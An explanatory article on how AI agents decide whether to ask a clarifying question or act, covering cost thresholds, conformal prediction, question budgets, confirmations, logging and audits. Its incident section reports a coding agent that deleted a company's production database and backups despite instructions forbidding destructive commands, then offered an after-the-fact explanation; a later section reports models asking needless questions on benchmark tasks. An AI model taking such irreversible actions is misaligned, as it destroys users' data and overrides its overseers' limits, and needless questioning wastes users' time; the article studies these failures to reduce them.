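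On customer-service tasks, the agent's average success rate was 15.4% without clarification, 14.9% when the untrained model asked questions, and 17.8% when the trained model did. The trained model intervened 1.3 times per task, compared with 4.2 for the untrained model. The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the 3-point gain on the airline tasks is one or two tasks per run.

Training reduced pointless questions, but the reward doesn't account for the time a user loses to a mistake or spends answering a question. Any question with a positive expected gain scores higher than not asking, whether a mistake would take up 5 minutes of the user's time or 200. The method improves an agent's questions more than its decisions about whether to ask, so a developer would still have to compare the value of an answer with the user's time.

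### A cutoff learned from past tasks

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options containing the right one at a chosen rate. It needs past tasks with known answers, but it doesn't need the model's probabilities to be calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. With 100 past tasks and a target of at most 10% errors, the method works like this:

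1. For each past task, the model gives a probability to each of several possible actions. The score of an action is 1 minus its probability.
2. The developer lists the score of the right action in each task and sorts the 100 scores from smallest to largest.
3. The 91st smallest score becomes the cutoff, because 0.9 × 101 is 90.9, rounded up to 91.
4. In a new task, the agent keeps every action whose score is no higher than the cutoff.
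5. If exactly one action remains, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

The right action's score in a new task is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions before, between and after the old scores. The chance that it falls at or below the 91st-lowest old score is therefore 91/101, or about 90%.

Suppose the 91st score is 0.70, so the meeting assistant keeps every Dana with a probability of at least 0.30. If it gives the Dana in finance 0.65 and the Dana in legal 0.35, both remain and it asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.15, only the Dana in finance remains and it sends the invitation. Exaggerating all the probabilities without changing their order would not change what it does, because the cutoff would move with them.

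In the robot experiments, the model wrote four possible actions and the program added a fifth, "an option not listed here". One robot worked in an office kitchen, where it might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one bowl was metal and the other plastic. The target was for 85% of plans to be correct, and the robot reached 87% while asking for help in 67% of tasks. Without help, 62% of its plans were correct.

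For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues used the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. When a robot sorted toy food, 76% of its plans were correct, just above the 75% target, but it needed help in 92% of trials.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over tasks and over possible sets of past tasks, so the cutoff from one particular set of 100 can fall short of it. If the scores have no ties, such a cutoff has about a 5.5% chance of keeping the right action less than 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter cutoff to be 99% sure of meeting the target. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

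The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the robot can carry out its plan. The kitchen robot chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%.

The method doesn't limit the error rate among the tasks on which the agent acts alone. Suppose it permits 10 errors per 100 bookings, and the assistant asks about 60 of the bookings, always including the right Dana among the choices it offers. All 10 errors can then fall among the other 40 bookings, making a quarter of those wrong. If a question takes 1 minute and an error loses 20, acting alone loses an expected 5 minutes per booking. The total would be 260 minutes, compared with 100 for asking every time. With 60 questions, the assistant would have to make fewer than 2 errors per 100 bookings to do better than always asking. The method doesn't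 account for the time lost to questions and errors, so a developer has to use those times to set the error target.

A system with a poor model can still meet the target, but it asks the user more often. If the model often gives the right action a low probability, the 91st score is high and more actions stay in the set. Ren and colleagues repeated the kitchen test with GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content. The system still reached 87% correct plans, but it asked in 86% of tasks, versus 67% with Google's PaLM 2. The developer can notice this kind of failure by counting questions.

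A change in the tasks does more damage, because the agent may give no sign of it. Suppose the assistant moves to a department where the right person gets a probability of at least 0.30 in only 70% of bookings. If the cutoff stays the same, the right person is missing from the set 30% of the time, yet the number of questions may not change. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), a study of failure detection in robots, the assumption that past runs represent future ones is often violated. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tests when robots should call for help, includes a setting with moved and unfamiliar objects, where the conformal guarantee no longer formally holds.

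Later work changes which rate the method controls or how it uses the remaining options. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to an agent that operates a phone, and aims to limit the rate of harmful actions among those the agent executes to a level the user sets. That rate is closer to what the user loses than how often a set contains the right option. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) accepts the model's answer if only one option remains, and otherwise uses the remaining options to choose which human expert should decide.

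Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, use the size of the set to choose questions. Their agent asks the question it predicts will leave the fewest options, instead of relying on the model's own uncertainty. In a game with 20 animals and free-text answers, this raised accuracy from 65% to 83% with about the same number of questions. With yes-or-no answers, accuracy rose only from 31% to 37%. In a medical test, the sets contained the right answer less often than intended for neurology questions, which Chan and colleagues attribute to having only 36 calibration examples.

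*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains why conformal prediction suits ambiguous requests. A robot can't independently verify which bowl the user meant, but it can use past examples to limit how often it gets this wrong. Conformal prediction is therefore a good choice for frequent, similar tasks with known outcomes, but a poor one for a new type of task.

### A limit on the number of questions

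A question budget limits how much of the user's attention an agent can take up, even if every estimate is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of one, two and three questions per session with eight models in customer service and shopping. Once an agent had used its budget, the software blocked further optional questions and the agent continued with what it knew. Identity checks and confirmations required by company policy didn't count toward the budget.

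The table compares each budget with unlimited asking, which earned 49.4 points out of 100, and uses the same user-attention cost as before.

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost (points) | Total reward kept | Reward from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last column better shows what users give up. Agents that couldn't ask at all would still have earned about 35 points, so asking added only about 14. Agents limited to one question lost half of that gain.

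The best question budget depends on the model and the task. For a user who would give up 3 points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B did best with a budget of two or three questions, while the other five models did best with one. On research questions, where the simulated user held up to 20 clues, budgets of one to eight questions reduced the attention cost by only 16% on average and lowered the reward by 3.1 points.

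In customer service, telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by 16%. With an adapted value-of-information gate, the attention cost was 30.7 on the paper's 100-point scale, compared with 29.5 for unlimited asking, and the reward was 2 points lower.

The gate was more lenient than the original rule. It allowed a question if the answer was expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation of the request by more than about 27 percentage points, regardless of how much harm a wrong interpretation would do. It did not check confirmations or suggestions. In the customer-support tasks, a rejected question still went to the user after being revised twice.

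In a check on three GPT models, 82% of the best questions passed the gate's threshold, and the median estimated rise was 45 points. Among the questions the gate approved, these estimates did not correlate with a separate language model's ratings of how useful the questions were. This fits the suspicion that models overvalue their questions, but the check didn't test the original rule.

Zhang and colleagues then removed most of the leniency by combining the gate with the same hard budget. On the three GPT models, agents with the gate asked as many questions as agents with only the budget, but their reward was 4.5 points lower. So the models asked worse questions with the gate than without it.

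A more successful check used a second call to the model before each question to compare the question with a record of everything the user had already said. At the same budgets, this reduced the attention cost by another 13% and lowered the reward by only 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with low usefulness ratings but only 5% of those with high ratings. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike. The check doesn't depend on estimated probabilities, because whether the user has already answered a question is a matter of fact.

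A question budget doesn't protect against silent errors. Suppose an assistant has used up its questions and reaches a booking where its confidence is 0.90 and an error would lose the user 200 minutes. Acting has an expected loss of 20 minutes, but the assistant can no longer ask the 1-minute question. Important confirmations therefore have to be exempt from the budget, as policy-required confirmations were in this experiment.

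### When to add a safety margin

Uncertainty about the question cost is not in itself a reason to ask more or less. Suppose the question cost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4 minutes, and the assistant can't tell which. The average is 2.25 minutes. With an error cost of 20 minutes, the threshold is 1 − 2.25/20, or 0.8875, the same as if the question cost were always 2.25 minutes.

Raising the threshold to 0.95 to be safe would make the user worse off. At a confidence of 0.93, acting has an expected loss of 1.4 minutes, and asking instead would lose the user another 0.85 minutes on average. Finding out the true cost of a question is more useful than adding a safety margin. At a confidence of 0.90, an assistant that knew this cost would ask when it was 0.5 minutes and act when it was 4, which would reduce its average loss from 2 minutes to 1.25.

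The error cost also enters the rule through its mean, but the mean can be far from a typical value. If an error is equally likely to lose 5 minutes or 80, the mean is 42.5 and the threshold is about 0.976. A developer who takes 20 as the middle value, because it is four times the low figure and a quarter of the high one, gets a threshold of 0.95. That estimate is biased, and using the mean corrects it without a margin. (If expensive errors are also the most likely ones, the developer needs the average of (1 − p)L over the tasks, because multiplying the two separate averages gives too low a figure.)

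A margin makes sense when the developer knows the direction of an error but can't yet correct it. If a new assistant's predecessor was always overconfident, the developer can lower the new one's confidence estimates until enough labelled bookings exist to recalibrate them. If colleagues took 15 seconds to answer each question while they were waiting for the assistant, the developer can add the time users need to get back to work after an interruption.

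It is better to adjust the wrong estimate than to change the threshold by a fixed amount, because the same change has different effects in different tasks. When an error wastes 20 minutes, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 has the same effect as lowering the estimated time a question takes from 1 minute to 0.6. When an error wastes 200 minutes, the correct threshold is already 0.995, and adding the same 0.02 would put it above 1, so the assistant would always ask.

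A loss the user can't recover from is a separate reason for caution. Minimising the average loss works for ordinary bookings because savings on many of them make up for an occasional mistake. Those savings can't make up for a mistake that ends a user's business or reveals a secret. The developer also can't learn the error cost of such an action by letting the agent get it wrong a few times.

### Confirmation for actions that can't be undone

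For these actions, the developer can require confirmation every time, whatever the agent's confidence. Suppose sending the budget figures to someone outside the company would lose the user 2,000 minutes, and answering a question takes 1 minute. The threshold is then 0.9995, and a developer would need about 6,000 successes in a row to show that the assistant's success rate exceeds it. Requiring confirmation wastes at most 1 minute per message, even if the assistant is always right.

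Mandatory confirmation still depends on the user reading the request. If the user catches only half of the wrong messages, the error rate above which asking is worthwhile doubles from 1 in 2,000 messages to 1 in 1,000. Mandatory confirmation also depends on a complete list of the actions that need it. The software that carries out actions should enforce the list, because an agent that misjudges a message may also fail to recognise that sending it is irreversible.

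The confirmation has to come before the first step that can't be undone. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that handing a decision to a person can recover the most before the agent commits itself and may recover less as side effects accumulate.

An example with 100 bookings shows how much these protections matter. In 60 easy bookings, the assistant's guess has a 98% chance of being right, and an error loses 20 minutes. In 30 ambiguous ones, the chance is 80% and the loss is the same. In the other 10, the chance is 98%, but an error loses 200 minutes. Asking a question always takes 1 minute. The figures are expected minutes lost. In the last column, the assistant understates its chance of error by a factor of five, so it reports 96% confidence for the ambiguous bookings and 99.6% for the rest.

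| Rule | Confidence correct | Chance of error understated fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.95 | 94 | 184 |
| Threshold of 1 − c/L for each booking | 64 | 184 |
| The same, with confirmation for the 10 important bookings | 64 | 154 |
| Always ask | 100 | 100 |

Including the costs saves 30 minutes when the confidence is correct. It saves nothing when the confidence is this wrong, because the assistant then acts on every booking under both thresholds. Mandatory confirmation protects the important bookings but leaves 120 minutes of expected losses on the ambiguous ones. A question budget wouldn't help, since the assistant asks too little. A conformal cutoff based on similar bookings would keep the same options in both columns, because the understatement doesn't change the options' order. But one error target for all the bookings wouldn't account for the higher stakes of the 10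 important ones.

Until the developer has enough outcomes to correct the confidence estimates, asking every time is the best of these four rules. It is also the only one whose loss, 100 minutes, doesn't depend on those estimates. But if a question took 4 minutes instead of 1, always asking would lose 400 minutes, more than twice as much as acting on every booking.

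## Finding which estimate is wrong in a running system

A silent error doesn't show which of the assistant's estimates was wrong. In one booking, the assistant's guess has a 0.85 chance of being right, an error loses the user 20 minutes, and a question takes 1 minute. An overconfident assistant that knows how long a question takes needs 0.95 confidence to act, and it acts because it reports 0.96. A calibrated assistant reports 0.85, but it assumes a question takes 4 minutes, so it needs only 0.80 confidence and also acts. Both send the user the same invitation, and in both cases acting loses the user 2 more minutes on average than asking would.

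The invitation doesn't even show that there is a fault. If a question really took this user 4 minutes, acting would have been the right choice.

### Why the wrong repair can seem to work

The overconfident assistant needs recalibration, and the calibrated one needs a lower question cost. Suppose the developer swaps these repairs. Dividing the overconfident assistant's question cost by four raises its threshold to 0.9875, so it now asks about this booking. Subtracting 0.11 from the calibrated assistant's confidence lowers it to 0.74, below its threshold of 0.80, so it asks too, and both repairs look successful.

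The harm appears on other bookings. If the overconfident assistant is overconfident only about ambiguous names, it may correctly report 0.98 for an easy booking. It used to act on that booking but now asks, and the user loses 0.6 minutes. The calibrated assistant goes wrong on a booking where an error would lose the user 100 minutes and it is correctly 99.5% sure. Its threshold there is 0.96, so it used to act. With 11 points taken off its confidence, it asks needlessly and the user loses half a minute.

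Watching more bookings may not show which estimate is wrong. The assistant acts when (1 − q)L′ is less than c′, so its choice depends only on the ratio of the two. It makes the same choice on every booking whether it reports a quarter of the true chance of error, assumes a quarter of the true error cost, or assumes four times the true question cost. To tell these errors apart, a developer needs the numbers the assistant used and separate measurements of the true values.

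### A deletion and an explanation written afterwards

Questioning an agent after a mistake is a poor substitute for a log. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent had found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Railway's interface let a single call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars.

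The company asked the agent to explain what it had done, and Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, the copy of the system used for testing. It added that its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them.

If that account is accurate, the agent's wrong confidence also made its estimate of the error cost wrong. Suppose losing a staging volume wastes 30 minutes and losing the production data wastes 10,000 minutes. An agent that is certain the deletion will stay within staging would expect to lose at most 30 minutes. If it saw a 1% chance that the deletion would reach production, that would add 100 minutes of expected loss, and a 1-minute question would be well worth asking. Recalibrating the agent's confidence that a deletion would fix the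 credentials wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was about what else the deletion would destroy.

But the agent's explanation isn't a record of what it estimated before it acted. A language model can write a plausible account of a mistake whatever caused it. A news brief, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, advises caution for this reason. The accounts also conflict about the request, which matters because misreading a request needs a different fix from acting without one. Business Today reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to clean up unused resources, while the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

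### What to log

The software should therefore record the agent's estimates before each action or question:

- the user's request and the action the agent intends to take
- its confidence, and which event that number describes
- the error cost, question cost and waiting time it assumes
- its choice, and the versions of the model and the prompt

Later, the developer adds the user's answer, the outcome, and whether an answer, a complaint or an audit revealed that outcome.

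The log needs to include the action the agent would have taken, even when the agent asks instead. If the log shows only that the agent asked which Dana the user meant and the user replied "legal", the developer can't tell whether the agent would have guessed correctly.

The developer can then check whether applying the rule to the logged numbers gives the logged choices. If the result is to ask but the assistant acted, the software or the model isn't following the rule, and better estimates won't fix that.

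### Errors that nobody reports

When the assistant asks, it learns what the user wanted, but when it acts without asking, a mistake comes to light only if somebody notices it. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 bookings without asking and gets 150 wrong. If users report a fifth of the mistakes, the log contains only 30, and the success rate appears to be 97%. That is close to the overconfident assistant's estimate of 0.96, so a calibration test on this log would detect almost no overconfidence.

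Answers to questions are biased in the other direction. The assistant asks when its confidence is low, so the guesses it logs before asking are probably worse than its usual ones. Their success rate doesn't reliably measure how often the assistant is right when it books without asking.

A random audit avoids both problems. The developer picks 100 of the 1,000 silent actions at random and has someone check each one against what the user wanted, whether or not anyone complained. If 15 are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 9% to 23%. Even the low end is above the 5% that a threshold of 0.95 allows, so on average the assistant should have asked about these bookings.

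If each check takes a minute, the audit takes 100 minutes. Over 1,000 such bookings, the silent actions have an excess loss of 2,000 minutes. The developer can also audit important bookings more often, if the log records each booking's chance of selection. A booking selected with a probability of 0.1 then counts as ten bookings in the averages, and one with a probability of 0.5 counts as two.

### Learning from questions that wait in a queue

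An assistant that learns from its own log can stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. Suppose its guesses are right 85% of the time on some type of booking, and it starts by asking. There is a 44% chance that its first five guesses are all right. If it then estimates its success rate at 100%, it acts on every later booking of that type without asking and never learns that its estimate is too high.

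*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when questions must also wait for a busy expert. In each round, a language model answers a query, and a score shows how many of its repeated samples agree. The system accepts the answer or sends the query to the expert. It learns whether the model was right only for queries it sends, and only once the expert reaches them in the queue.

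When the success rates are known, the best policy is the rule with the threshold 1 − c/L, except that c includes the extra waiting that one more query causes for everything behind it, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. The proposed method, KL-PBD, works with unknown success rates. For each level of agreement, it uses the lowest rate still reasonably compatible with the results so far, starting at zero. The system therefore keeps asking about a level until there is strong evidence for trusting it or the queue gets too long.

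Saketos and colleagues prove that the total excess loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as long as no success rate is too close to a threshold without equaling it. In the worst case, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries.

The tests of the method used recorded answers from small Qwen models to maths and medical questions. A wrong answer added 1 unit of loss, an expert review 0.25, and each round of waiting 0.03 per query. The table shows the average total excess loss over 100,000 queries for two of the nine combinations of model and questions.

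| How the system estimates success | Medical questions, Qwen3-4B | Maths questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate | 100 | 299 |
| Less cautious version | 40 | 115 |
| Observed success rate | 2,237 | 1,141 |
| Agreement score taken as the success rate | 2,579 | 102 |
| Cautious estimate, ignoring the queue | 7,611 | 23,363 |

Using the agreement score as the probability of being correct worked on the maths questions because the score was nearly calibrated there. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time when all its samples agreed. Using the observed success rate failed in the way the example of the five guesses suggests. On the maths questions, this method's excess loss ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and runs with fewer questions to the expert usually had higher losses.

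This caution leads to many interruptions when the threshold is high. For 1,000 bookings and a threshold of 0.95, with no queue, the formula for the cautious estimate requires 173 correct guesses in a row before the assistant may act on a type of booking. Random audits of silent actions can supply the same evidence without interrupting every user, but they find mistakes only after the assistant has acted.

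KL-PBD corrects only the confidence estimates. It assumes that the expert is always right and takes the costs as given, so if the developer entered the wrong question cost, it would ask at the wrong times even after learning the success rates perfectly.

### Replaying eight bookings

To tell wrong confidence estimates from wrong cost estimates, the developer can rerun the logged decisions, correcting one set of estimates at a time. The next table shows eight bookings. The measured success rates come from audits and answers for bookings of the same type with similar confidence. The measured costs come from the time a sample of users lost to mistakes and questions. Each cost column gives the assistant's assumption, then the measurement, in minutes.

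| Booking | Confidence | Measured success | Error cost | Question cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 20 / 20 | 1 / 1 | acts |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 20 / 20 | 4 / 1 | acts |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 20 / 20 | 4 / 1 | acts |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 5 / 20 | 1 / 1 | acts |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 100 / 20 | 1 / 1 | asks |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 20 / 20 | 1 / 1 | asks |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 20 / 20 | 1 / 4 | asks |
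| 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 20 / 20 | 1 / 1 | acts |

The replay goes as follows:

1. Compute each booking's excess loss from the logged choice and the measured values.
2. Replace the confidence with the measured success rate, keep the assumed costs, and see what the rule would have chosen.
3. Restore the logged confidence, replace the costs with the measured ones, and run the rule again.
4. Replace both.

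The next table gives the excess loss after each run, in minutes.

| Booking | As logged | Success rates corrected | Costs corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 0 |

Bookings 1 and 6 have a wrong confidence estimate, and bookings 2 and 7 have a wrong question cost. On booking 3, correcting either estimate is enough. Booking 4 needs both corrections, so a developer who tried one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. On booking 5, the overconfidence and the inflated error cost cancel out, and correcting only the costs causes a silent error.

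Correcting the success rates alone saves 8.6 minutes, and correcting the costs alone saves 7. These savings add up to more than the total of 12.6, mainly because both include the 5 minutes from booking 3. To divide the total fairly, the developer can average what each correction saves when made first and when made second. This attributes 7.1 minutes to the success rates and 5.5 to the costs. If there is time for only one correction, correcting the success rates is better here because it leaves 4 minutes of excess loss instead of 5.6. The developer can divide the costs' share further by correcting the error cost and the question cost in separate runs.

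Eight bookings are enough to show the method, but a real log needs far more. The measured success rates are estimates, so the developer should redraw the audit sample at random many times, repeat the replay each time, and check whether the same correction usually performs best.

The arithmetic guarantees that the run with both corrections shows no excess loss. If users still lose more time than that run predicts once both corrections are in place, the cause is something the replay left out, such as slow replies or answers that didn't settle the matter. A replay also works only for single decisions. In a long task, a question at step three would have changed the later steps, and the log doesn't show what those steps would have been.

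### What Claude Code's question rate shows

A company that runs an agent usually knows how often it asks and how often users stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports both for Claude Code, its coding agent, based on interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more often on more complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it.

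Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. They also let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in. The interruption rate can therefore rise without the agent making more mistakes.

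Anthropic takes Claude's extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the figures. The warning is justified, because complex tasks contain more decisions. An agent that asked about a random 2% of its decisions, regardless of how unsure it was, would ask at least once in 18% of tasks with 10 decisions and in 40% of tasks with 25.

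The reasons for stopping don't settle the matter either. Claude sorted a sample of its own stops by cause:

- 35% offered the user a choice between approaches.
- 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results.
- 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests.
- 12% were to request missing credentials or access.
- 11% were to get approval before an action.

An agent that lacks a password it needs can't act, so it has no choice but to ask for it. When the agent asks the user to choose between approaches, the question may be essential or pointless, depending on whether the user cares which one it takes.

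Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which may mean Claude should have asked a question. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure includes mistakes that nobody noticed.

Users' answers would be far more informative if Claude Code logged the action it intended before each question, because we could then measure how often the answers changed that action. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, for example, a group of questions is worth asking if the answers change the intended action more than 5% of the time. The agent was therefore right to ask even if users confirmed nine out of ten intended actions.

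### Pairs that differ only in whether a question is needed

A developer can also test an agent on tasks where the right choice is known in advance. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built such tasks in pairs. Both tasks in a pair have the same kind of gap or restriction, but only one requires the model to intervene, either by asking a question or by proposing to relax a requirement that nothing can satisfy. A solver works out the right choice, so no human or language model has to judge it.

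In one pair of tasks, four residents rank four apartments, and the model must pick the apartment whose worst ranking is least bad. In one task, the model doesn't know whether the first resident prefers apartment 3 or apartment 1. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should choose it. In the other task, the model doesn't know whether that resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2. Whichever one the resident prefers wins, so the model has to ask.

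The models made most of their mistakes on tasks where they should have acted. Each model had 2,160 of these tasks and 2,160 that required an intervention. GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 wrong decisions on tasks where it should have acted, an error rate of 14%, compared with under 1% on tasks that required an intervention. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 wrong decisions on tasks where it should have acted, and its error rates were 22% and 4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened unnecessarily in 11.3% of cases and missed a needed intervention in 5.5%.

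One of Claude's needless questions was whether a meeting participant preferred slot 3 or slot 4. Slot 2 was the best choice under one preference and tied with slot 4 for best under the other, so Claude could have chosen slot 2 without asking.

A wrong question cost can't explain why an agent asks a question when the answer can't change its action, because that answer is worth nothing. A matched pair can therefore reveal a fault in how the agent values answers, which the replay of the eight bookings can't detect because it counts every answer as useful. A developer could build a pair for the two Danas by asking the assistant to reserve a room near Dana's desk. The assistant should reserve the room if both Danas sit on the same floor, and ask which Dana the user means if they sit in different buildings.

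The test counts acting as justified only if one action is right in every possible case, whereas an ask-or-act rule also allows an action that is very likely to be right when a mistake would do little harm. Some of the missed interventions could therefore be good decisions for a busy user, but the unnecessary questions would waste any user's time.

These results seem to contradict Matsnev's, in which GPT-5.1 missed about half of the incomplete household requests. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues' prompts state which preference is missing and list asking among the permitted replies, while Matsnev's agents had to notice the gap themselves. A model may overlook gaps in ordinary requests and still ask too readily when a prompt points one out, so a developer needs to test both cases.

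The required format of the reply also changed the decisions. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 77% of pairs with the original instructions and in 98% when the prompt spelled out exactly what each kind of reply had to contain, although the facts and the decision rule were the same. On another set, spelling out the contents raised Astra's figure from 86% to 89%, and asking for supporting evidence as well, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised it to 95%. This suggests some needless questions came from a failure to work through the possibilities. An edit to a prompt can therefore change how often an agent asks even if the tasks and the users' costs stay the same, so a developer should rerun the matched pairs after each edit before adjusting any estimate.
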